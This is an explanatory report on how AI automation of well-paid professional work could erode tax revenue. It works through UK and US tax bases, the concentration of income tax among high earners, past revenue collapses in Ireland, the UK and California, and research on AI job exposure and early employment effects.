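# Public Revenue When AI Automates Professional Work

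## How taxes on paid work fund the state

Governments in rich countries raise much of their revenue from pay, through income tax and social contributions from employees and further contributions from employers. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing share of the tasks of programmers, accountants, lawyers and other well-paid office staff, who pay a disproportionately large part of these taxes. Some economists and policy researchers argue that AI makes public finances fragile. If firms spend less on salaries and earn more in profit, they argue, the state collects less, because many countries tax profit more lightly than pay. Others reply that earlier waves of automation left workers' share of national income roughly unchanged, or that a richer economy will bring in more tax anyway.

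### The main taxes in the United Kingdom

Income tax is one of four taxes that together bring in two-thirds of the UK's public receipts. People pay it on wages, self-employed earnings, pensions, rent, interest and dividends. The rates rise in steps, so high earners pay a larger fraction of their income than low earners. Employers deduct most of the tax from wages before paying their staff, through Pay As You Earn (PAYE). The self-employed, and people with substantial income from property or shares, report their income themselves through self-assessment.

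National insurance is the UK's version of what other countries call social contributions or payroll taxes. Employees pay it out of their wages, and employers pay a separate charge on top of those wages, so a job costs the employer more than the salary. Both payments stop if the job ends. People pay no national insurance on pensions, rent or dividends.

Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on spending. Each business in a supply chain adds VAT to its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases, so the final customer bears the cost. Corporation tax is a tax on company profits, which are what remains of a firm's income after wages and other costs. Its main rate has been 25 per cent since April 2023. A firm that cuts its salary bill and keeps the saving therefore reports a higher profit and owes more corporation tax, which replaces some of the lost tax on pay.

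The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster of the UK's public finances, published new figures in October 2026. The table's amounts for the financial year 2026-27 come from the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

| Tax | Who pays, and on what | Receipts, £ billion | Share of all receipts | Share of GDP |
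|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Individuals, on wages, pensions and other income | 365.4 | 27.8% | 11.5% |
| National insurance | Employees and employers, on wages; the self-employed, on earnings | 214.2 | 16.3% | 6.7% |
| VAT | Consumers, on most goods and services | 186.4 | 14.2% | 5.9% |
| Corporation tax | Companies, on profits | 109.0 | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| All current receipts | | 1,316 | 100% | 41.4% |

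Council tax, business rates, fuel duty and many smaller taxes supply most of the rest. Income tax and national insurance together make up 44 per cent of all receipts, or 49 per cent if about £133 billion of non-tax receipts is excluded. Some of that money does not come from work, since income tax also falls on rents and dividends. PAYE and national insurance alone make up 39 per cent of receipts, and even PAYE includes some tax on pensions.

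The UK is set to rely more heavily on taxing pay. The OBR expects taxes to rise from 36.0 per cent of GDP in 2025-26 to 38.6 per cent in 2031-32, with income tax and national insurance accounting for 1.6 points of that 2.6-point rise. The government has frozen most of the income levels at which each rate begins until April 2031, so as wages rise, a larger share of each pay packet is taxed. The OBR estimates that if earnings in 2031-32 were about 6 per cent higher than forecast, a typical forecast error, income tax and national insurance would raise £50 billion more. A similar error on consumer spending would add only about £10 billion to VAT. Errors in the other direction would reduce revenue by about as much.

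### How much US federal revenue comes from work

The US federal government has no VAT, so it relies more on taxes on pay. Writers on AI and taxation put the share of federal revenue from these taxes at 84 per cent, three quarters or two thirds. The figures differ mainly because the writers count different taxes as taxes on work.

In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study from the research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) add all individual income tax to all payroll tax for 2024 and arrive at 84 per cent of federal revenue. This is an upper limit on the share that comes from paid work, because individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and business profits, which AI might well increase.

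The three-quarters figure comes from *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). The paper starts from almost the same total, with payroll taxes at about 36 per cent of federal tax revenue and individual income taxes at about 49 per cent. It then subtracts the roughly one-fifth of income tax that people pay on business and investment income, or about 10 points, which leaves 75. The remainder still includes tax on retirement income, although pensions already being paid do not shrink when a law firm hires fewer junior lawyers.

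The two-thirds figure comes from another RAND publication, Wenger (2026), *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, which states that "labor taxes generate two-thirds of federal revenue". Counting only the money that passes through employers' payrolls gives roughly that share. A newsletter by viewfromthepeak, *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, puts the income tax that employers withheld in fiscal 2025 at about $1.95 trillion and payroll taxes at $1.58 trillion, for a total of about $3.5 trillion. Individual income taxes of $2.6 trillion made up more than half of federal revenue in 2025, according to Angelo (2026), *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*. Total revenue was therefore below $5.2 trillion, and the payroll money was a little over two thirds of it. Wenger may have counted differently, and a newsletter is weak evidence,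 but this kind of count comes closest to measuring the revenue lost when a salary stops.

All three figures leave out the states, which raise much of their revenue from sales taxes. Comparing these figures with the UK's 44 per cent, which covers the whole public sector, therefore exaggerates the difference between the two countries.

### Revenue as a share of the economy

Economists divide national income into the labour share, which people receive for their work, and the capital share, which is mainly profits, interest and rent. The US labour share was mostly between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy.

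An effective tax rate is the tax actually paid on a kind of income, divided by that income. It usually differs from the rate set in law, because allowances and reliefs reduce the bill and some taxpayers avoid part of it. Dividing viewfromthepeak's total for federal tax collected through payroll by roughly $13 trillion of wages gives an effective federal rate on US labour of about 27 per cent.

With these two ideas, revenue as a share of the economy, *t*, fits on one line:

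*t* = (labour rate × labour share) + (capital rate × capital share) + consumption taxes

The labour rate is the effective rate on pay, including income tax and both kinds of national insurance. The capital rate is the effective rate on profits and other income from capital. Consumption taxes, such as VAT and fuel duty, are counted as a percentage of the economy. The line leaves out some receipts that do not depend directly on how income is split between work and capital, such as property taxes.

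Suppose that labour income is taxed at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, that labour receives 60 per cent of national income and capital the rest, and that consumption taxes raise 10 per cent of national income. Total revenue is then 24 + 8 + 10, or 42 per cent of national income. If the labour share falls to 55 per cent and nothing else changes, revenue falls to 22 + 9 + 10, or 41 per cent, because taxes on labour raise two points less and taxes on capital raise only one point more.

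Because the two shares always add up to 100 per cent, the change in *t* equals the change in the labour share multiplied by the labour–capital tax gap, which is the labour rate minus the capital rate. In the example, the gap is 20 points, so the five-point fall in the labour share lowers *t* by one point (20 per cent of five). If a country taxed both kinds of income equally, the gap would be zero and a shift from pay to profit would not reduce its revenue.

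*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) applies this formula country by country and puts Italy's gap at 24.3 points. In a scenario where private-sector automation advances by 5 percentage points, the shift away from pay costs Italy revenue worth 1.11 per cent of value added, a measure of output close to GDP. Together, these figures imply that the labour share falls by about 4.6 points.

Raising the tax rate on labour can offset a fall in labour's share of output only up to a point, because labour taxes cannot take more than all of people's wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove in the working paper behind their article that the maximum revenue from labour taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches one.

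The formula's main weakness for professional work is that it treats each rate as a fixed average. Someone on a high salary pays well above the average labour rate. If AI cuts high salaries in particular, the average rate falls along with the labour share, and the state loses more than the formula suggests. But if AI makes pay more unequal, that would tend to raise revenue, according to a paper by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

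### Three meanings of falling revenue

A government's cash revenue is *t* multiplied by the size of the economy, so revenue can grow while *t* falls. In the round-number example, an economy about 2.5 per cent larger offsets the drop from 42 to 41 per cent. Iselin and Nunn find this pattern for the United States. In their rapid-growth scenario, AI raises federal revenue by as much as $216 billion by 2030, or 3.3 per cent above the official baseline. The gain would be roughly twice as large if the labour and capital shares stayed at their 2026 levels.

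A fall in cash revenue is rarer, and usually happens because the thing a government taxes is disappearing. The OBR expects fuel duty to peak at £26.6 billion in 2028-29 and drop to £24.4 billion three years later as drivers switch to electric cars. Price and Suresh describe one way AI could reduce total cash revenue. If very cheap AI services push prices down across the economy, the cash value of output could fall, and tax with it, even though the country produces as much as before.

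Revenue can also fall as a share of the economy, and the warnings about AI mostly concern this. Korinek and Lockwood, for instance, expect US payroll taxes to decline "as a fraction of GDP". The share matters because the salaries of nurses, teachers and other government staff have to keep some pace with everyone else's, so the government's costs tend to grow with the economy. Cash figures can therefore mislead. Between March and October 2026, the OBR raised its forecast of receipts in 2030-31 by £20 billion, but forecast receipts as a share of GDP rose by only 0.1 percentage points because the OBR also raised its forecast of cash GDP.

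Capital gains tax, which people pay on the profit from selling shares and other assets, is one of the least predictable taxes in the UK. Over the last ten forecasts by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the estimate for the year ahead missed by an average of 24.5 per cent, against 4.3 per cent for all receipts. The tax is hard to forecast because share prices swing and a fairly small group of wealthy taxpayers can choose when to sell. Receipts in 2025-26 were 78 per cent higher than the year before, partly because people had sold assets early to get ahead of an expected tax rise. The OBR expects receipts to grow from £26 billion in 2026-27 to £41 billion in 2031-32. If AI shifted income from salaries to gains on shares, revenue might hold up on average but become much harder to budget around.

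### The argument that public finances are fragile

Fiscal fragility is the risk that one shock to a narrow part of the tax base (the income, spending or property on which a tax falls) opens a budget gap that a government cannot close quickly. Price and Suresh and Korinek and Lockwood both make versions of the case that AI creates such a risk. Broken into steps, it runs as follows:

1. Taxes on paid work supply a large part of public revenue, and a small number of well-paid professionals pay much of them.
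2. AI will do enough of these professionals' work to cut what they earn in total, beyond changing their daily tasks.
3. The money that employers save will go to profits, foreign suppliers or lower prices, and the government will collect less tax on it than it collected on the salaries.
4. The economic growth that AI brings will not make up the difference.
5. Public spending will not fall to match, and may rise as people who lose work claim benefits.
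6. Taxes on consumption will not fill the remaining gap.

If all six hold, a state that depends on professional salaries is fragile, and how fragile depends on its tax gap and the room in its budget. That room can be small. The OBR forecasts that the UK government will meet its main budget rule in 2029-30 by £15 billion, less than a third of what a typical error in the earnings forecast could cost two years later.

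ITIF rejects the second premise, arguing that workers who lose jobs to automation frequently move into new occupations and citing the long stability of the US labour share. That stability is good evidence about pay in general but weaker evidence about one highly taxed group, whose earnings could fall a long way without changing the national figure much. Temporary job losses can also hurt public finances. In RAND's simulations, Price and Suresh find a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even when displaced workers look for and find new jobs at similar pay.

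The premises on growth and spending are harder to separate than the list suggests. The OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth by the medium term, and faster growth should help any budget. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a US scenario in which AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP. Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from programme spending growing more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters and politicians would accept this, because US governments have for decades kept most kinds of spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly constant as a share of GDP. If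 that continues, much of the reduction in debt disappears.

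## Why a small number of professionals pay so much of the tax

The first premise of the fragility argument is that a few well-paid people pay much of the tax. A tax base can be narrow in three ways, each with a different risk.

Concentration by person means that a small fraction of taxpayers pays a large share of a tax, so revenue is at risk from their individual decisions, such as moving abroad or delaying a sale of shares. Concentration by occupation or sector means that many of the biggest payers do similar work, so one change in their industry can cut all their incomes at once. Concentration by type of tax means that a government relies heavily on one or two taxes, as the UK does on income tax and national insurance.

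Being very rich doesn't necessarily mean being exposed to AI. The UK's 100 biggest taxpayers paid £5.5 billion in income tax and capital gains tax in 2024-25, an average of £55.1 million each (Young, 2026, *Top 100 taxpayers' average tax bill rises to £55.1m, HMRC data shows*). The total rose by a third in a year, perhaps partly because people rushed to sell assets before capital gains tax went up, but it still equals less than 2 per cent of the year's income tax. People with bills that size probably get more of their income from business profits and investments than from salaries, so software that drafts contracts doesn't directly threaten the tax they pay.

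Emigration is a more obvious risk with this group. Wealth Club, the investment firm that obtained the figures, surveyed 341 millionaires in September 2026 and found that 61 per cent had at least considered leaving the UK because of tax. The firm has an interest in the result, and only 16 per cent said they were actively planning to go. The people who matter for AI's effect on tax revenue are further down the income scale, and there are many more of them.

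### The official shares

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, estimates that the 1 per cent of income taxpayers with the highest total incomes owed 27.2 per cent of all income tax in 2023-24, the latest year based on actual tax records. It projects 26.6 per cent for 2026-27. Financial Planning Today's *Nearly 2.5m more higher rate taxpayers over past two years* reports both figures. The top 10 per cent paid over 60 per cent in 2023-24, according to the House of Commons Library, the UK parliament's research service. In 2022-23 they paid 60.3 per cent and received 34.4 per cent of taxpayers' income, according to HMRC's *Bulletin* (2025).

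The UK had 36.7 million income taxpayers in 2023-24, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Number of higher-rate taxpayers soars due to frozen thresholds* (2026), so the top 1 per cent was about 367,000 people and the top 10 per cent about 3.7 million. According to HMRC's *Personal Incomes Statistics 2023 to 2024* (2026), a person needed £207,000 before tax to be in the top 1 per cent and £67,400 to be in the top 10 per cent. Many mid-career solicitors and software engineers earn enough to be in the top 10 per cent.

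Part of the concentration comes from applying tax rates that rise with income to unequal incomes, and policy changes have added to it. The top 1 per cent's share of income tax rose from 25 per cent in 2007-08 to 30 per cent about a decade later, although their share of income did not rise. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, attributed this to tax reforms, including higher taxes on large incomes, according to Financial Accountant's *UK’s top 1% of earners pay over third of all income tax*. Over the same period, the tax-free allowance went up, so many low earners stopped paying income tax.

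The share peaked at 30.7 per cent in 2021-22 and has since slipped, mainly because frozen allowances are bringing more people into the tax. This broadens the base, but much of the growth is among people who have crossed £50,270, where the 40 per cent rate starts. HMRC projects 7.7 million taxpayers in that band in 2026-27, a third more than three years earlier. In 2023-24 the fifth of taxpayers with incomes above £50,000 paid 71.1 per cent of all income tax. The tax now depends slightly less on the very rich, but not much less on office professionals.

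### Why the published figures run from 27 to 38 per cent

Newspapers and campaigners quote very different figures for the top 1 per cent, and most are correct for what they measure. The IFS counts the top 1 per cent of all adults, including those who pay no income tax, and publishes one figure with national insurance and another without. Wealth Club's data, reported in Scottish Financial News' *Top 1% paid third of UK income tax and CGT bill*, cover the 500,000 people who paid the most income tax and capital gains tax combined.

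| Share of the tax | Who is in the group | Which tax | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2% | Top 1% of income taxpayers | Income tax | 2023-24 | Financial Planning Today |
| 28% | Top 1% of adults | Income tax and national insurance, without the employer's part | 2018-19 | IFS |
| 28.5% | Top 1% of income taxpayers | Income tax | 2022-23 | HMRC |
| 30.7% | Top 1% of income taxpayers | Income tax | 2021-22 | HMRC |
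| 33% | 500,000 biggest payers, about 1.4% of taxpayers | Income tax and capital gains tax | 2023-24 | Scottish Financial News |
| 34% | Top 1% of adults | Income tax | 2018-19 | IFS |
| 37.7% | Everyone who pays the 45% rate, 2.4% of taxpayers | Income tax | 2023-24 | HMRC |

The share of income tax paid by the top 1 per cent depends on whether that means the top 1 per cent of adults or of taxpayers. In 2014-15, 43 per cent of UK adults paid no income tax, according to an earlier IFS briefing on tax records. The top 1 per cent of adults was therefore 540,000 people, who paid a larger share of the tax than the 310,000 people in the top 1 per cent of taxpayers.

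Adding national insurance lowers the figure, because employees pay a much lower rate on salary above £50,270. The 38 per cent figure matches the share paid by everyone on the 45 per cent "additional rate", not the share paid by the top 1 per cent. It rose from 34.0 per cent in a single year, largely because the government lowered the threshold for that rate from £150,000 to £125,140.

### Bankers, lawyers, accountants and the people just below them

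The top 1 per cent of adults get 65 per cent of their income from employment, and the wage earners among them work disproportionately in finance, according to the IFS study of 2018-19 tax records. The self-employed among them tend to be partners in professional firms, including large legal and accountancy practices, and average £423,000 a year. Those who own and run a company average £294,000 and work in a much wider range of industries. Miller (2023), in *Top incomes and tax policy*, gives a "broad brush stereotype" of middle-aged men in London who are "bankers, lawyers or accountants" or run their own businesses. London has 13 per cent of UK adults but a third of the top 1 per cent and nearly half of the top 0.1 per cent.

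This concentration by occupation matters for the effect of AI on revenue, but AI could increase the tax that partners pay. A partner in a law firm takes a share of the profits. If the firm replaces junior lawyers with AI and its clients keep paying the same fees, the partner earns more and pays more tax. This is one reason why rising inequality can raise revenue. The state would lose revenue from partners mainly if competition pushed fees down, or if clients used AI to do the work themselves.

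The next 9 per cent of adults look more vulnerable than the top 1 per cent. In 2018-19 they had incomes between about £44,000 and £130,000. By Miller's figures, they paid 34 per cent of income tax, the same share as the top 1 per cent. With employees' and self-employed people's national insurance included, they paid 33 per cent of the total, against 28 per cent for the top 1 per cent. Few of them own the firm they work for, so they are less likely to receive the profit when software takes over part of their job.

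The people in the top group also change. The IFS briefing found that a quarter of the top 1 per cent of taxpayers in one year have left the group by the next, and only half remain after five years. Revenue depends on well-paid posts continuing to exist, whoever holds them.

Figures by industry are rougher. City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*, a newspaper article that draws on government and industry data, reports that financial and related professional services generated £110.2 billion in tax in 2024, or 12.3 per cent of the total. The article describes the sectors most exposed to AI as producing "the bulk" of tax revenue, but an eighth, though a lot for one group of industries, is not the bulk. The figure also leaves out the accountants, lawyers and programmers who work for hospitals, retailers or the government, so it is a poor guide to how much tax depends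 on professional work.

### One salary against five

Two employers each pay £150,000 a year in wages, one to a single professional and the other to five people on £30,000 each. At 2026-27 rates for England, Wales and Northern Ireland (Scotland sets its own income tax bands), the first payroll yields nearly twice as much tax.

Income tax normally leaves the first £12,570 of a person's income untaxed. The next £37,700 bears 20 per cent, income from there to £125,140 bears 40 per cent, and anything above that bears 45 per cent. Anyone with more than £100,000 loses £1 of the untaxed allowance for every £2 above that level, so at £125,140 the allowance has gone. The professional therefore pays:

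- 20 per cent of £37,700, which is £7,540
- 40 per cent of the next £87,440, which is £34,976
- 45 per cent of the last £24,860, which is £11,187

That makes £53,703. Each of the five workers pays 20 per cent of £17,430, or £3,486.

Employees pay national insurance of 8 per cent on earnings between £12,570 and £50,270 and 2 per cent above that, so the professional pays £5,011 and each of the five others pays £1,394. Employers pay 15 per cent of each worker's earnings above £5,000, which is £21,750 for the professional and £3,750 for each of the others.

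| | One worker on £150,000 | Five workers on £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | £53,703 | £17,430 |
| Employee national insurance | £5,011 | £6,972 |
| Employer national insurance | £21,750 | £18,750 |
| Total | £80,464 | £43,152 |

Employee and employer national insurance together raise almost the same amount from both payrolls, about £26,800 from the professional and £25,700 from the five workers. Nearly all of the £37,300 difference is income tax. The five workers each have a personal allowance, which together exempt £62,850 of their pay from income tax, while the professional has none.

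If the professional loses the job and finds another at half the pay, £75,000, the tax falls by 61 per cent, from £80,464 to about £31,400.

The example is starker than real life. Many high earners put part of their salary into a pension, which lowers or delays the tax. The £80,464 is also a gross loss, and corporation tax could replace part of it.

### Three narrow tax bases that failed

The three historical cases below show how quickly a government can lose a narrow tax base, although technology did not replace the taxpayers in any of them.

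Ireland had the steepest fall. During its housing boom the government came to rely on taxes that rose with property prices and sales, such as stamp duty on purchases, VAT on new homes and capital gains tax. Corporation tax, stamp duty and capital gains tax supplied about 30 per cent of tax revenue in 2006, up from about 8 per cent in 1987. When the market collapsed, stamp duty receipts fell by roughly three-quarters between 2006 and 2009, and capital gains tax receipts by more than four-fifths between 2007 and 2009. Total tax receipts fell by 30 per cent, from about €47 billion in 2007 to €33 billion in 2009. The budget went from near balance to a deficit of about 14 per cent of GDP, part of which was the cost of rescuing banks.

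The Irish government introduced a levy on gross incomes in 2009, cut public servants' pay, and in late 2010 agreed an €85 billion rescue package with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. In 2013 it introduced an annual property tax, which owners pay whether or not anyone is buying houses.

Ireland lost revenue so quickly because stamp duty is charged on transactions, and that revenue almost disappears when people stop buying houses. By contrast, a profession that is losing work to AI still earns salaries for years. Ireland's economy was also shrinking, so the lost property income did not reappear elsewhere as profit, whereas some of the money that AI saves on salaries should. AI could still be worse in one respect, because house sales eventually recover and demand for junior accountants may not.

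The UK's tax losses after 2008 were concentrated in finance and property. Before the financial crisis, banks and other financial companies paid about a quarter of all corporation tax, and by 2009-10 their payments had roughly halved. Stamp duty on property fell from about £10 billion to under £5 billion in one year. Total receipts, however, fell by only a little over 1 per cent of GDP between 2007-08 and 2009-10, according to the House of Commons Library. Government borrowing rose much more, from about 3 per cent of GDP to about 10, mostly because public spending kept growing while the economy shrank.

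The government responded with a one-off 50 per cent tax on large bank bonuses. From April 2010 it also taxed income above £150,000 at a new 50 per cent rate and phased out the tax-free allowance as incomes rose above £100,000. It raised VAT to 20 per cent in January 2011 and cut spending. The income tax changes made the state more dependent on high earners, though HMRC estimated that people brought £16 billion to £18 billion of income forward into 2009-10 to avoid the new rate.

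For now, the government opposes measures as broad as a VAT rise. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) "rejects broad-based tax rises" and uses some of the room in the government's budget rules to absorb higher interest on its debt, which leaves less room for any other shock.

In 2008 the banks' profits collapsed first, and their staff's pay held up better. Replacing staff with AI would instead lower pay and probably raise profits, so corporation tax would cushion the fall in tax revenue rather than cause it. The 2008 shock was also temporary for much of the industry, as the £110.2 billion that City AM reports for 2024 suggests.

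California looks like the closest match, because its main tax is a steeply rising income tax on a population with many highly paid technology workers. The state's income tax raised about $45 billion in the financial year 2000-01, well over half of its general fund revenue. The next year, after technology shares crashed, it raised about $33 billion, roughly a quarter less. Californians' reported capital gains fell by around 70 per cent between 2000 and 2002, and much of the income from share options, which the state taxes as pay, disappeared too.

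California could not borrow as freely as a national government. Legislators filled much of the gap with delayed payments, one-off transfers and debt, but the shortfall kept coming back. Voters removed Governor Gray Davis in October 2003 and approved up to $15 billion of bonds in March 2004 to pay off the accumulated deficit. Ten years later they approved a stronger reserve fund, which receives part of the capital gains revenue in good years.

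California's losses came mainly from the end of a share boom that the state had been taxing, rather than from ordinary salaries. If AI succeeds in replacing professionals, shares in the companies that sell or use it will probably rise, and a state with California's tax system could collect more from investors while collecting less from programmers. A repeat of 2001 would be more likely if investors lost faith in AI companies. The revenue could then disappear within a single tax year, whereas it would fall gradually if firms hired fewer graduates.

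## How exposure to AI turns into lost earnings

The second premise of the fragility argument is that AI will reduce the total earnings of well-paid professionals. Software that can draft a contract reduces lawyers' total earnings only if law firms use it, they then need fewer lawyers, and the lawyers who lose work end up earning less elsewhere, and none of these steps is certain.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
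|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI becomes able to do some of a job's tasks | The tasks need physical presence, trust or judgement in unfamiliar cases |
| Adoption | Employers start using AI for those tasks | AI costs too much or makes too many errors, or the law requires a person |
| Displacement | Employers dismiss people, hire fewer or cut hours | Lower prices bring in more work, or staff use the saved time for other tasks |
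| Re-employment | Some of the people affected stay out of work | Other employers hire them |
| Pay in the new job | Those who find work earn less than before | Their experience is worth as much to the new employer |

Multiplying the steps together gives a rough size for the loss:

*lost pay* = exposure × adoption × displacement × (1 − re-employment × new pay)

Suppose AI could do 20 per cent of professionals' work, employers use it for half of that, and 40 per cent of the work it takes over ends in lost jobs or hours. Professionals then initially lose 4 per cent of their total pay. If three-quarters of the people affected find jobs at 80 per cent of their old pay, they recover 60 per cent of that loss, and the final loss is 1.6 per cent of professional pay. These numbers are only illustrative. Lost jobs include posts that firms would have filled with graduates but leave empty, because an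 empty post yields no more tax than one that an employer has cut. The calculation leaves out people who keep their jobs, whose pay AI could raise or lower.

### How researchers measure exposure

Most researchers start from O\*NET, a database that lists the tasks of 923 occupations. Experts or an AI model rate how much of each task AI could do, and the researchers average the ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to its more important tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), lists estimates of the share of all jobs exposed to AI that range from 5 to 60 per cent.

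The highest estimates include jobs that AI would only assist. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* reports that, by the International Monetary Fund's measure, about 70 per cent of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60 per cent in the US.

Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures and finds marked differences, though the ones published since 2021 agree more closely. One of the seven, based on records of what people ask AI systems to do, ranks teaching, coaching and advising as highly exposed, but people who often consult AI may not be losing any work to it.

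The choice of exposure measure can change a study's result. Chopard and colleagues reproduce a test by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who applied five exposure measures to the same question about unemployment. With two of them, unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. With the other three, they found no statistically significant difference.

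### The Coface study

*The Next Automation Frontier* (Arquié, Duthoit and Subileau, 2026) breaks each O\*NET task into small actions made up of a verb, an object and a context, such as "summarize / text / confidential". The paper is a collaboration between Coface, a company that insures businesses against customers who don't pay, and the Observatoire des emplois menacés et émergents (OEM), a French research body that studies threatened and emerging jobs.

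Fixed rules then score each action. Verbs such as "calculate" and "translate" start with high scores, and "design" and "solve" start lower. Working on data or text raises the score, while sensitive material or a confidential context lowers it. The same job therefore always gets the same score, whereas ratings by an AI model or a panel of experts can vary. The rules still depend on the researchers' judgements about what AI does badly.

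The study scores every occupation at several stages of AI development. Its main results are for a stage called "Special Agent", in which AI agents built on existing language models carry out whole workflows and people check the work at set points. This stage requires better engineering but no scientific breakthrough.

| Group of occupations | Share of task content at risk |
|---|---|
| Engineering and computing | 29% |
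| Legal and financial | 27% |
| Creative and content | 27% |
| Management and administration | 24% |

Management and administration accounts for 28 per cent of the task content at risk, because so many people work in it. Among the best-paid tenth of workers, 20 to 25 per cent of task content is at risk, compared with 14 to 19 per cent for the whole workforce, depending on the country. The UK is near the top of that range. The figure is 0.1 per cent for metal pourers and 8.2 per cent for mental health counsellors.

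A score of 27 per cent does not mean that 27 per cent of lawyers will lose their jobs. Arquié and colleagues suggest that an occupation changes deeply once its score passes 30 per cent, as 120 of the 923 occupations do. Earlier studies treated only scores above 70 per cent as a sign of high displacement risk. Arquié and colleagues also acknowledge that their study does not account for slow adoption, rising demand or new kinds of work. It provides good evidence for the exposure step but little evidence for the other steps.

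The scores could still be too low for some jobs. The rules give AI low marks for handling errors and improvising, but its ability to write software on its own improved notably in early 2026. If agents keep improving faster than the rules allow for, the figure for engineering and computing will go out of date first.

The Coface results imply that AI threatens well-paid work most, which is the worst case for tax revenue. *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in the UK Civil Service. The researchers used an AI model to score 1.5 million tasks from 193,497 job adverts. About 18 per cent of the jobs scored high enough for full automation, and many of the most affected tasks were clerical work in lower grades. Nearly half of the most senior roles had low exposure. The researchers valued the gains from redesigning jobs at £5.2 billion and the savings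 from replacing people at £1.1 billion.

The Civil Service is a single employer, and its work differs from private professional work such as legal research for clients. But if private firms followed the same pattern, AI would affect modest earners first and the Treasury would lose less revenue.

### The OBR's estimate for the UK

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) separates workers whom AI could replace from workers whom it could help. Over the next ten years, about 10 per cent of the UK labour force could be exposed to substitution, and a further 30 per cent could have their work complemented. The OBR notes some support in the literature for more substitution after that, but calls this very uncertain.

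The 10 per cent is a share of workers, and Coface's UK figure of almost 20 per cent is a share of tasks, so they don't contradict each other. If five solicitors each hand a fifth of their work to AI, the team could shrink to four, or it could stay at five and take on more cases.

Chopard and colleagues cite field experiments in which AI raised software developers' productivity by 26 per cent. An employer could then write the same amount of software with about 21 per cent fewer developers. If lower costs brought in 26 per cent more work, it would still need all of them. Office software similarly made accountants more productive, and demand for them grew. The effect on employment depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which exposure scores do not measure.

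### Jobs, pay and tax up to late 2026

*AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from the Danish central bank (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), reports that the share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet paid off.

Overall employment shows little damage. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Chopard and colleagues list five recent studies of total employment, and only one, on the UK between 2021 and 2025, found a fall.

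The clearest change is in the hiring of young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the least exposed, leaving the most exposed group about 19 per cent behind the least exposed. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

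The researchers do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after US interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduate unemployment in official US survey data for the summer of 2026, even when it counts people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Unemployment could stay flat even if graduates miss out on exposed jobs, as long as they take other work. The state would then lose only the difference in tax between the two jobs, which depends on what the other work pays.

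European evidence also points to reduced hiring. Bonin and colleagues compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that did not. By late 2025, employment at the adopters was about 11 per cent below its earlier trend, relative to the other firms, and 25 per cent below in exposed occupations. The whole effect came from lower recruitment, rather than dismissals, at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Firms that already planned to stay small may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the comparison does not prove that AI caused the difference. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at heavy users of AI was no different from that at other firms.

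Evidence on pay is less consistent. Neither Bonin and colleagues nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay had adjusted, though Brynjolfsson's American data cover only base salaries and so miss bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a banker's or programmer's taxable income. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found no effect on employment, but real wage growth 6.7 per cent lower after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily. It put the lost income at $28 billion a year, about 0.2 per cent of US wages. Most of the loss fell on low-paid workers, with no significant effect on top earners. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their study is the outlier among these. If they are right, the loss has so far fallen mainly on people who pay little income tax.

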